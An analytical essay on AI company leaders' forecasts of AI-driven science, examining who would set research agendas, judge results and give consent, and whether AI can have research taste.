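# Who directs research when AI does the science: agendas, approval and consent in AI developers' essays

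## What do the essays picture when AI does the science?

Since 2024 the heads of two AI companies have published essays forecasting that AI systems will soon do most scientific research, and that decades of progress will then happen within a few years. Dario Amodei, who wrote most of the essays, trained as a biophysicist and is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both write at length about how fast research could go and what it could achieve, but give less space to who would decide what the systems study, or who would have a say before the results changed people's lives.

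### The texts

The first essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), appeared in October 2024 and describes the world Amodei hopes for if AI goes right. It makes forecasts in five areas, beginning with biology and health, for the five to ten years after a sufficiently capable AI arrives. Amodei calls these forecasts guesses and writes that all of it could easily be wrong, but he gives numbers and a mechanism, so a reader can check whether the forecasts are consistent.

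Altman's shorter and looser essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, followed in June 2025. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. He also raised the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month". That passage concerns research on AI itself, such as better algorithms and new computing hardware, which doesn't require waiting for animals to age, as some biology experiments do.

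In his 2026 essays, Amodei takes the picture from 2024 as given and works out its consequences. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January) discusses the dangers and repeats his earlier definition of the technology. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) proposes new laws. It also describes an imagined virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on general science, military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) calls for slower development of AI, while repeating that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November), Amodei recalls that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the most effective way to speed up biomedical research.

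Amodei used the phrase "age of miracles" in a 42-minute video for investors, not in any of these essays. Anthropic released the video on 10 November 2026 ahead of its stock market listing, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*, and the phrase drew a lot of criticism that month. In the video, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past, he thought in less than a decade. In 2024 he had already wished for a generation of children to whom disease would sound the way bubonic plague sounds now. But in the first essay the five to ten years start only once the very capable AI exists, while in the September essay and the video they start today. The September essay also used "could" where the video uses "will".

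Torres (2026) made a different complaint in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, arguing that cures are the sales pitch and the real aim is to replace the human condition with a posthuman one. As evidence, Torres cites a passage of the 2024 essay in which Amodei expects people to gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls "biological freedom". The charge of concealment is hard to sustain, because the passage has been on Amodei's own website for two years. Still, the investors heard only about diseases, and Amodei's ambitions in the essay are wider.

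### Powerful AI and the virtual biologist

Amodei finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence, imprecise and overloaded with science fiction. He writes of "powerful AI" instead, and gives it six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which means it can prove unsolved theorems or write a difficult piece of software from scratch.
2. It has every channel open to a person who works remotely, from text and video to the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, and take directions from people or give them, with more skill than the most capable humans.
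3. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task that somebody gives it, as a good employee would, and ask for clarification where necessary.
4. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, and in theory could design its own.
5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The outside world may respond more slowly than that.
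6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or join forces on one, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular jobs.

He summarizes the six properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They define what the system can do. They don't specify who assigns the tasks in the third property, or when people direct the machine and when it directs them in the second.

Amodei pictures a "virtual biologist", an AI that does everything biologists do. It designs experiments and gets them run, either through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a principal investigator (the scientist who heads a laboratory) tells graduate students. It also invents new methods of measurement. This is his answer to a standard and reasonable objection from biologists, that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve what there is, so poor data would still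 limit its results. The same idea applied to other fields is the virtual scientist, an AI that does all of a researcher's work.

### Why ten times faster and not a hundred

Amodei bases his forecast for biology on an estimate that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks a large supply of talented researchers would raise their rate tenfold or more. At ten a year, five to ten years would produce as many major discoveries as human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

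The arithmetic also depends on the claim that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries. If it doesn't, and the other half of progress keeps its old pace, ten years would bring 55 years' worth of advance instead of 100, which would still be extraordinary.

Amodei gives three reasons why more intelligence should help so much. The same few people tend to make these discoveries again and again, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. And the successful projects were often scrappy ones that nobody had thought promising.

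This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Scientists who make one great discovery get money, staff and their pick of students, so resources could also explain their repeated success. CRISPR may have had to wait for other tools and findings, in which case cleverer biologists would have had to wait too. Amodei adds that the scientific community often held up promising work by failing to support it, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. In that case, people with money and standing had to decide to support the work, and a million more geniuses asking the same committees might not have got that support sooner.

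Amodei's reasons for stopping at tenfold come from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once the planes run out, more pilots are of little use. He asks in the same way what research runs short of when intelligence is plentiful, and his limiting factors are these:

- The speed of the physical world. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies in humans take years or even decades.
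- Data. Biology has plenty, but little of it isolates the effect a researcher cares about. Amodei once collected data on the proteins in cells, and complains that such data often cannot show which kind of cell a protein came from, or at what stage of the cell's life.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that an enormous increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
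- Human constraints. In biology these come in mainly with clinical trials and their rules.
- Physical law, the one factor he treats as absolute.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Amodei said that two of these factors, the physical world and the limits of human institutions, would hold back AI's benefits most, according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). He expects intelligence to find ways around most of the factors in time, for instance through laboratory methods that replace live animals. He also expects them to dampen the effect of AI systems building better AI systems, since a more intelligent system would still have to wait for the same slow experiments.

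Amodei writes that getting 100 years of progress in one year would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and laboratories. Each experiment has a delay that thinking does not shorten, and researchers have to repeat the cycle some minimum number of times because they cannot deduce everything by logic. Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones. Yet in the same paragraph he says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which would be at least a hundredfold rate. The two remarks are consistent because he limits how soon the progress could arrive but sets no firm limit on how much there could be by then.

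An invented example shows the difference. A project needs five experiments, one after another, and each takes 12 months in the laboratory and 6 months of thought. The table gives the project's total length under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Length of one step | Length of the project |
|---|---|---|
| People do the thinking | 18 months | 7.5 years |
| An AI thinks 100 times faster | 12 months and 2 days | 5.0 years |
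| The AI thinks, and a person then takes a month over each step | 13 months | 5.4 years |
| The AI plans so well that three experiments are enough | 12 months and 2 days | 3.0 years |

If thinking were a hundred times faster, the project would go one and a half times as fast, and instant thinking would do no better. The last row is a real possibility, since Amodei expects AI to learn more from each round of experiments, but that speedup is also far short of tenfold.

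Most of the compression must therefore come from running many projects at once. Amodei relies on this because he thinks many of the big discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on each other. If a field has 100 projects of this kind under way, it finishes about 13 a year at the human pace. To finish ten times as many, about 133 a year, with each taking five years, it would have to keep about 670 going at once. Five times during each project, somebody must decide which experiment to run and with what aim. The number of these decisions would rise from about 67 a year to about 670.

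People could still make these choices. At a month for each choice, 670 choices would occupy about 56 people full time and, according to the table, delay any one project by around five months in five years. In slow laboratory science, AI's speed alone therefore doesn't exclude people from the decisions, though they might not understand what they were deciding. But if the experiment is a computer run that takes one day, a step lasts about three days, and taking a month to decide each step would make the project roughly twelve times as long. Altman's decade of research in a month belongs to this second kind of work, and it leaves hardly any time for human decisions.

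### The forecast in late 2026

The period that the 2024 essay forecasts begins only once powerful AI arrives, which has not happened yet. Amodei wrote then that it could arrive as early as 2026. At Davos, Observer reported, he guessed that AI would be broadly better than all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In January 2026 he put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further, and in June he thought it likely if the trend held for another year or two. The earliest date has slipped by about a year in twenty months. That is a small miss for a forecast of this sort, but it means the essay's central claim about biology remains untested.

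AI has gone furthest in software. Amodei wrote that by June AI models were producing most of the code at the major AI companies. By September he believed that AI was advancing drastically faster because it had begun to help build its successors. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own industry, but his account fits his theory, since programming involves almost none of the waiting that he lists among the limiting factors.

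AI has achieved much less in medicine so far. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic collected drug developers' replies to the investor video. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said that his company had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. His experience with existing tools counts against the video's promise of results within a decade of today, but not against a forecast about a system nobody has built yet. Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, replied that most of biology is still unmapped and that proof in randomised human trials takes the longest. Both are on Amodei's own list of limiting factors, but Ricks gives them more weight.

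Even Amodei's figures leave little time for the cures in the video. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators, and NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* gives 10 to 12 years for drug development as a whole. Unless approval gets much faster, as he wants it to, the cures would have to enter the pipeline by about 2029.

He has conceded some of this. In the June essay he wrote that nobody knows exactly how AI will speed up biomedicine. In August, as Kalinic notes, he posted that talk of AI curing cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people think it is deceptive. In another recent video, which Torres quotes, he said the major diseases would end in five, ten or fifteen years, but he did not know which.

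### Five decisions, and two kinds of good question

All 670 choices in the example are about what to try next. A research project also involves other kinds of choices, and AI could take over some kinds without taking over the rest.

An AI company might set its systems to develop a drug for chronic kidney disease. Someone first has to choose that problem over others, such as malaria or baldness. The problems chosen, and their order, make up the research agenda. Someone then directs the work by picking the protein to target, ordering the mouse study and dropping a compound if it poisons the mice. When the data come in, someone must accept or reject the result, since the drug may have slowed the loss of kidney function or the healthier patients may have ended up in the treated group by chance. In most countries, a drug regulator then decides separately whether to permit the drug's use. Finally,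 a patient consents to receive the drug or refuses. The order is not strict, since trial volunteers have to consent long before a regulator permits the drug's use.

Today the head of a laboratory often makes the first two decisions, within what funders will pay for. But the five decisions need not stay with the people who make them now. People might choose the disease and let an AI direct everything up to the final data. An AI might choose the disease as well, and a human committee might still refuse to believe the result. A regulator can approve a sound drug that hardly any patients want.

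The essays mostly don't discuss a distinction within the first decision, between fruitful questions and worthwhile ones. A question is fruitful if work on it is likely to yield a discovery, and worthwhile if people have reason to want the answer. A kidney drug almost identical to two already on sale may be fruitful to pursue but barely worthwhile. A cure for a rare inherited kidney disease would be worthwhile even if nobody can yet see a way to begin. Research shows in time which questions were fruitful. Facts about how many people suffer, and how badly, help in judging which questions are worthwhile, but no experiment shows whether kidney patients should come before malaria patients.

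Amodei's case for the tenfold speed-up is entirely about fruitfulness. Biologists overlooked CRISPR, a fruitful line of research, for 25 years, and a cleverer researcher, human or artificial, might have spotted it sooner. His examples of worthwhile research are mostly ones that hardly anyone would dispute. He picks biology as the area where progress can most directly and unambiguously improve human life, which is surely right for Alzheimer's or cancer. It is less clearly right for control over appearance and reproduction, which Amodei also forecasts and Torres objects to.

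People can agree that every disease on a list deserves a cure without agreeing on which to work on first. By Amodei's account, laboratories, animals and trial volunteers would still be scarce even if thinking became abundant, so a "country of geniuses" would have to put some patients' diseases ahead of others.

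## Who chooses the problems in the essays?

Neither Amodei nor the heads of the other AI companies name a person or body that would decide which diseases to work on first. In some passages of their essays, the author chooses what the AI will work on. In others, the choice is made by the AI, its users, or society as a whole. The writers switch between these four without comment, often within one essay.

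### The author and his list

Amodei's 2024 essay covers the five categories he is "most excited about": biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He chose them for their potential to improve human life directly, and he says he leaves out other applications, including robotics, manufacturing and energy. None of the five is devoted to physics, astronomy or pure mathematics, although he later counts curiosity among the basic human intuitions.

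In biology, he expects natural infectious disease, most cancer, most genetic disease and new cases of Alzheimer's to end or nearly end. He also lists better treatment for diabetes, heart disease and most other ailments, biological freedom, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. His list for neuroscience runs from curing depression and schizophrenia to making ordinary experience better for everyone.

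Formally, this is a forecast of what human biologists would achieve unaided over the next century. It carries over the preferences of the people who run and fund science today, even though a forecast seems a neutral way to make a list. In *A new golden age of discovery*, a policy essay from the AI company Google DeepMind, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out that neglected tropical diseases get relatively little research money and that crop scientists concentrate on the pests of rich countries. If AI did a century of research on that pattern in ten years, people with those diseases and farmers in poorer countries would still be the last to benefit.

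Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made rich countries richer and healthier while doing little for poor ones. But he treats this mostly as a problem of getting treatments to people once they exist, and says less about which treatments researchers should look for. He also warns against seeing companies as shaping the world on their own, and his essay doesn't oblige anyone to follow it. Still, he runs a company that is trying to build the AI it describes.

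### The AI as chooser

Elsewhere in the same essay, AI chooses what to study. In a footnote, Amodei writes that AI may help with being "smarter about choosing what experiments to run", so that a second round of experiments can focus on the key questions. His argument for the tenfold speed-up goes further, since it relies on AI pursuing ideas that scientists overlooked or failed to support. He similarly recalls that many researchers in neuroscience, his former field, worked on what he now considers the wrong questions about learning, and he expects AI neuroscientists to make better use of what AI has taught people about intelligence.

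This helps only if the AI's judgement counts for more than that of the scientists who overlooked the idea. Whether an AI has the skill for that is a separate question. Amodei imagines an AI that has the skill and chooses both the experiments and the lines of research.

These choices about which questions are fruitful are hard to separate from choices about the aim of research, so people would struggle to set the aim and leave only the route to the AI. Amodei imagines discoveries that include better control over stem cells, which could regrow damaged tissue, and a way to switch off the immune system selectively, which could treat autoimmune disease. Suppose that a laboratory has room for only one of these, and its AI picks the immune system because it expects results there two years sooner. Patients with multiple sclerosis then gain and patients with damaged hearts wait, although no person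 decided that they should.

Amodei has a partial answer, because he thinks most progress in biology comes from general tools. A more selective version of CRISPR would help people with many different genetic diseases, so the decision to develop it doesn't yet favour any one group of patients. Somebody still has to choose between patients when turning the tool into a treatment for a particular disease, and the trials then need scarce volunteers and take years.

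### Users with ideas

Altman gives the choice to users. He writes that the AI industry is building a brain for the world, which will be personalized and easy for everyone to use, and that "we will be limited by good ideas". Engineers at start-ups have long mocked "the idea guys", who need others to turn their concepts into products, but Altman expects these people to thrive.

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that individuals should choose how to use superintelligence, the industry's word for AI far more capable than people. He calls it an open question what people will direct it towards, and he wants everyone to have one of their own and "direct it towards what they value in their own lives". He contrasts this with others in the industry, whom he doesn't name, who would direct superintelligence centrally, automate all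 valuable work and leave humanity to live on a dole. He argues that progress in science and health has always come from people pursuing their individual aspirations.

This is partly true. According to Griffin and colleagues, AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, was originally inspired in part by a student friend of Demis Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind. The friend was obsessed with how proteins fold. But "always" is too strong. As Amodei notes, it took top-down campaigns to eradicate smallpox and nearly eradicate polio and guinea worm. And most of Zuckerberg's examples of what people would do with a personal superintelligence are private, such as being a better friend or having adventures.

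A user with a good idea for a malaria vaccine could ask an AI for a design, but she would then need cell cultures, animals and thousands of volunteers to test it. Altman calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limiters on human progress, and argues that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. If Amodei is right about the limiting factors, this won't hold in biology for at least some years. A good idea may be enough in software or mathematics, but in medicine whoever controls the laboratories would choose which users' ideas to pursue.

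Money also affects who chooses the problems. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes how more capable models expand what customers can afford to do, such as entering a market that a business could not serve profitably before. Users make these choices, but users with more money can make more of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company's median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Amodei puts yearly output per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000, which would pay for a little over three days of this use. The gap may shrink, since Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. For now, though, the people who suffer most from malaria are also among the least able to pay for an AI to work on it.

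### Society and its bounds

The same Altman essay also gives the choice to society. Altman writes that if society can harness "the collective will and wisdom of people", it will make plenty of mistakes but learn quickly and get the most out of the technology. He thinks users should have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on". He wants the world to start discussing those bounds soon, but proposes no vote, body or procedure for settling them.

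Setting bounds on research is a modest form of choice, because bounds rule out some problems without ranking the rest. A country could forbid research on new pathogens, and its laboratories could still work on baldness before malaria. OpenAI gives a small example from its own work. In August 2026, for security reasons, it restricted where staff could run its most advanced model, Astra. In the following week, the computing power for experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss. The restriction stopped some of the research, and people at the company found other uses for the chips.

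Altman wants more than bounds on what AI systems may do. For him, solving the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, means getting them to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". Anyone who knew what that was would have a research agenda. His example of failure is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by serving their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. So he doesn't think a system should simply give users what they respond to, and somebody would have to find out what they want in the long term.

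Amodei mentions a possible tool for this, AI that could collect citizens' opinions and help them find common ground. Anthropic has worked on early versions with the Computational Democracy Project. Amodei presents it as a way to improve democratic politics and doesn't suggest using it to choose research.

### How Google DeepMind picks a problem

Griffin and colleagues describe a method for choosing problems at Google DeepMind. A team first asks whether a problem is significant enough to justify a large investment of time and resources. Hassabis pictures science as a tree of knowledge and looks for "root node problems", whose solutions would open up new branches of research. Predicting the structure of proteins was one, and quantum chemistry is another.

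The team then asks whether the problem suits AI. It looks for an enormous number of possible solutions to search through, plenty of data, and a clear measure of success. If some of the inputs are missing, the team sets the problem aside until they exist. The team also has to state the problem at the right level of difficulty, so that it yields intermediate results. If the problem is too hard, the researchers can't tell whether they are making progress.

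Most of these tests measure how fruitful a problem would be. Even root nodes are chosen for the research and applications they would unlock, which need not match how many people they would help or how badly off those people are. Requiring data can also disadvantage people whom science already neglects. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that studies of the genetic causes of disease rely heavily on people of European ancestry. A disease that mainly affects other groups may therefore look less suitable for AI because fewer people have studied it. Griffin and colleagues also report a worry that scientists could focus too much on the problems that suit AI best, and they recommend continued support for research that doesn't use it.

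Their proposal to governments is more open than the method they describe for their own laboratory. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 unsolved problems that had a great influence on the mathematics of the following century. Griffin and colleagues want policymakers, AI laboratories and science funders to issue a public call for an equivalent list of problems for AI, with a major global fund behind it. Each entry should explain:

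- why the problem is important
- why it suits modern AI
- why others might neglect it
- what data is missing
- how to judge progress in the near term.

This call is the closest any of these essays comes to a procedure for setting an agenda, and it includes direct questions about importance and neglect. However, it would go to scientists and technologists, and Griffin and colleagues don't say who would pick the winners.

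One of them, Pushmeet Kohli, returned to the subject in 2026 in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, writing that "we" are turning from solvers of puzzles into "the architects of profound questions". Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a case in which a person chose the question. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked an AI agent how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and within two days it returned five possible explanations in order of priority. But Griffin, Kohli and their colleagues also imagined AI models trained to come up with scientific problems of their own, so people may not be the only ones choosing the questions.

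### The "people" at OpenAI

OpenAI makes the plainest claim about who chooses the problems. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In the same post, which concerns research on AI itself, OpenAI wrote, "People still set our research priorities". It added that people also judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

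As evidence, OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI. The scheme's first category, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. It made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This supports the claim only weakly, because a decision takes few words. If an agent advises a team in one line to drop a project, and the team does so, the advice hardly shows up in a count of output.

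OpenAI doesn't name the people who choose the problems, but the word "our" suggests they are its own staff. It calls every member of its research organization a "researcher", including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, but it doesn't claim that all of them set priorities. According to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Mark Chen took on a larger role as chief research officer in March 2025, in which he would "drive scientific progress" and integrate research more tightly with product development. So the choice probably belongs to a fairly small group of managers and senior researchers who have to think about products as well as knowledge.

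They don't include the public, although OpenAI opens the same post by saying that highly capable AI must be democratically governed and that people everywhere need a meaningful voice in how it develops. The two statements are compatible if the public decides whether and how AI research goes ahead and the company decides what to study within those limits, as in Altman's idea of bounds. In the later post about its business, OpenAI repeated the sentence without the word "our", as "People still set research priorities". Someone who reads only that version could take it as a statement about science in general, although OpenAI is describing itself.

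OpenAI's leaders have also made a broader promise. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out a plan for the company in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes them as writing that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". That role seems to be meant for everybody. Three months later, OpenAI reported something much narrower, that its own people choose its own research.

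### Why Amodei thinks the goals are "overdetermined"

It wouldn't matter much who chose the goals if any reasonable chooser would pick roughly the same ones. Amodei argues for something like this agreement at the end of his essay. He finds his vision radical but also blindingly obvious, even "overdetermined". He means that people who tried to imagine a good world in many different ways would all end up with roughly the same vision as his.

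His argument, put into steps, goes like this:

1. Children should not die of a disease that people can prevent.
2. Everyone's children deserve that protection equally.
3. So people should band together and apply their intellects to providing it.
4. Other intuitions are just as widely shared. Those who attack others without need should face punishment, consistently from one person to the next, and people should have autonomy and responsibility over their own lives.
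5. Intuitions of this kind (he names fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy) are hard to argue with, and they add up over time in a way that destructive impulses often don't.
6. Taken to their logical conclusion, they lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. Humanity was already headed there, at least as a statistical tendency, and AI can get it there sooner.

The early steps are strong. Few people would reject the first, and anyone who accepts it for their own children will find it hard to explain why it shouldn't apply to other people's children.

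The fifth and sixth steps need historical evidence, and Amodei offers little. He cites *The Player of Games*, in which a man from a free and tolerant society beats the emperor of a cruel one at the emperor's own game, but this is a novel, and its author, Iain M. Banks, decided who won. Amodei also refers to a blog post by Scott Alexander, which argues that competition defeats itself, and to the saying about the arc of the moral universe. His own chapter on governance is much gloomier. He sees no strong reason there to think that AI will favour democracy and peace, and calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he found it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems were mature enough to handle the power that AI would give them. He isn't contradicting himself outright, because a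 destination can be obvious and still hard to reach. But he can't rely heavily on where humanity was headed if he doubts that it will get there.

Overdetermination also requires different starting points, but Amodei's intuitions all belong to one liberal tradition. Someone who puts duty to family above personal autonomy, or who sees ageing as a proper part of life, would accept the first three steps and might still not arrive at biological freedom and a 150-year lifespan. Even the AI executives have somewhat different visions. Altman imagines space colonization and high-bandwidth links between brains and computers, and expects some people to "plug in". Amodei regards uploaded minds and space exploration as science-fiction baggage that puts people off.

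Amodei concedes part of this just before he makes the argument, writing that some people may not find his vision desirable because "it embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". The two remarks are consistent if the general direction is obvious and the details are open to dispute. But a research agenda consists of details, and people who agree that the world should be healthier and freer may still disagree about what laboratories should do next year.

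Amodei's remarks on economic policy are even harder to reconcile with letting the AI choose. He doubts that an AI could plan an economy, which he thinks is too complex for anyone to manage centrally, and says governments should not hand their economic policy to such a system "even if it could do so". He doesn't say why, but presumably it is because economic policy divides limited resources between people who want different things. That reason would also apply to research as long as laboratories and trial volunteers are scarce. Amodei could reply that he doesn't object to advice, since he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" helping poor countries to grow if their governments choose to adopt them. That would keep people in charge of the agenda. He could also reply that research is different because everyone wants the cures, but this depends on the goals really being overdetermined,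 which varies a good deal across his list.

### Malaria, long life and good moods

Childhood malaria is the case that best supports Amodei's argument. The first three steps apply to it directly, and it is hard to think of a moral or religious tradition that would prefer the children to die. Any disagreement would be about the means. Amodei mentions a one-time vaccine, mosquitoes infected with a bacterium that stops them carrying the disease, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and could wipe the mosquitoes out. He likes the mosquito methods because they take one or a few central actions, whereas a treatment campaign has to reach millions of people one by one. People who all want malaria gone might still disagree about exterminating a wild insect, so somebody has to decide which method researchers develop first.

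Agreement on a goal also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Hardly anybody would defend letting people suffer from neglected tropical diseases, but Griffin and colleagues note that these diseases get relatively little research money. An AI company that took the first three steps seriously would have to put them ahead of diseases whose patients can pay.

Amodei's main argument for doubling the human lifespan is that it would continue a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the last century, so another doubling would bring it to 150. He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing would take quite different methods. The moral argument is also different, because nobody has yet lived to 150, whereas saving a child from malaria gives her the length of life that other people already have.

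He could extend his first step gradually. If a death from disease at 5 is bad, so is one at 50, and it is hard to name the age at which a preventable death stops being a misfortune. This is a good argument for welcoming longer lives but a weaker one for giving them priority, since a laboratory that works on the years from 90 to 150 isn't working on the years before 5. Autonomy doesn't settle the question of priority either. It supports letting people take a drug against ageing once one exists, but my freedom to live to 150 doesn't oblige anyone else to use scarce laboratory time to make it possible.

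Longer lives also affect people who don't want them. If the number of births each year stayed the same, doubling lifespans would eventually double the population, and judges, landlords and professors could hold their positions for a century. Amodei considers the effect on pensions, which he expects to be good because more people would be of working age. Others might worry about the effect on the young.

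Amodei's discussion of mood starts with depression, addiction and schizophrenia. These ruin lives, and the case for curing them is nearly as strong as the case for curing malaria. He then moves on to everyday problems, such as those of people who are quick to anger, have trouble focusing, are fearful or anxious, or "react badly to change". He also hopes to improve ordinary experience, so that moments of love, beauty, inspiration or meditative peace fill a larger part of people's lives.

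Researchers can measure progress against malaria by counting deaths, but before they try to improve mood, somebody has to decide what counts as better. Anger is sometimes the right response to an injustice, and whether it is a fault to react badly to change depends on the change. Some people would react badly to a century of science arriving in ten years, and it would be troubling if that science produced a treatment for their reaction. Amodei describes such treatments as something people would choose for themselves, and many surely would, as they already choose coffee. But he also expects better mood and focus to raise productivity, and better mental health to reduce support for authoritarian leaders. So employers and governments would have their own reasons to want the research done, and they might disagree with patients about what a good mood is.

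Amodei writes that one item on his list, screening embryos for complex traits, will be controversial, though he guesses that most people would support screening for severe or debilitating mental illness. That guess is sensible, and the same pattern holds for most of the list. The closer a goal is to preventing an early death or obvious suffering, the more the intuitions he describes as shared support it. Surveys would be needed to show how many people want a 150-year life or a better baseline mood, and he cites none.

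The best defense of Amodei is that he never claimed to settle the agenda. He thinks it would be valuable for experts in biology, economics, international relations and other areas to write a better version together, and he describes his essay as "a starting prompt for that group". On this reading, he is inviting others to disagree with his list, and it is more useful for being specific because vague goals would be much harder to argue with.

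This reply answers the charge that he is dictating to everyone else, but not the question of who should be in the group. A biologist can judge whether a single-dose vaccine or a gene drive is likely to stop malaria sooner, and an economist can estimate what either would cost. But neither has any special knowledge of whether extending old people's lives should wait until fewer children die.

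## Can an AI choose good research questions?

Research taste is skill at picking fruitful questions and promising approaches before the results are in. A biologist needs it, for example, to judge whether a vaccine or a gene drive will stop malaria sooner. Amodei's tenfold speed-up depends on AI having a lot of it. He believes that scientists who were smarter and better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds of major discoveries in biology. A sufficiently intelligent system will have research taste if taste is mostly a matter of intelligence, but extra intelligence will help less if luck, money or stubbornness matters more.

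### Is taste a form of intelligence?

Amodei's first sign of skill is that the same few researchers make major discoveries repeatedly. A simple calculation rules out pure luck as the explanation. If 100,000 biologists had an equal chance at each of 30 major discoveries (30 years' worth at his rate of one a year), any two discoveries would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to the same biologist. There are 435 possible pairs of discoveries, so the expected number of pairs by the same biologist is about 0.004, and even one biologist with two discoveries would be a surprise.

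Unequal access is harder to rule out. If only 300 laboratories have the money, equipment and staff to make such discoveries, the same calculation gives about 1.5 repeats, even though it assumes all 300 have equally good taste. Reputation adds to this effect, because a scientist who is already famous often gets most of the credit for joint work. Separating skill from these advantages would require comparing scientists who started with similar resources, which Amodei doesn't do. Skill probably still explains some of the pattern. But that skill may include patience, or a willingness to look foolish for ten years, and a more intelligent AI wouldn't automatically have more of either.

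Amodei's CRISPR example is weaker than his dates make it look. Japanese researchers found the odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't know their function. Biologists first proposed that the sequences belonged to an immune system in 2005, after matching parts of them to viral DNA, and experiments confirmed it in 2007. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their method of cutting DNA with CRISPR in 2012, so the delay after biologists learned what CRISPR was for was five to seven years. For much of the time before 2005, biologists had too few viral sequences to compare. A cleverer researcher might still have saved some years, but this history also supports a point that Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* makes in reply to Amodei, that many bottlenecks in biology are biophysical rather than computational.

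Amodei concludes that ingenuity, and not just concentrated resources, drives discoveries, because many successful projects had scrappy origins and some were afterthoughts. But small projects are far more common than big ones. If 1,000 small projects each have a 1 percent chance of a major discovery and 20 big ones each have a 10 percent chance, the small ones will make about ten discoveries and the big ones about two, even though each big project is ten times as likely to make one.

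The discoveries that began as afterthoughts don't fit well with the idea of taste, either. If the discoverers expected little from the work, they succeeded by trying something and noticing that it worked, not by foreseeing which question would be fruitful. An AI could do that too, perhaps better than people, since millions of copies could each try something. This would help only if the copies tried different things, and in biology it would take a lot of laboratory time.

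### Wolf's obedient students

*The Einstein AI model*, published in March 2025, replies to Amodei's forecast of a compressed 21st century. Its author, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He agrees with Amodei that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, but he thinks current methods will produce "a country of yes-men on servers".

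Wolf argues from his own experience. He was a top student who could predict the exam questions, but was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who struggled to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He concludes that Newton and Einstein differed from good students in kind, because they could ask questions nobody else had asked and doubt what everyone took as known, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the earth goes round the sun. AI developers measure progress with hard questions that have known answers. Wolf expects this to produce models that resemble very obedient students, and no scientific revolutions until developers find a way to reward models for questioning what they have learned. He later told Fortune (2025) that language models predict what is likely, while in discovery and art people want the most interesting thing, which is seldom the most likely one.

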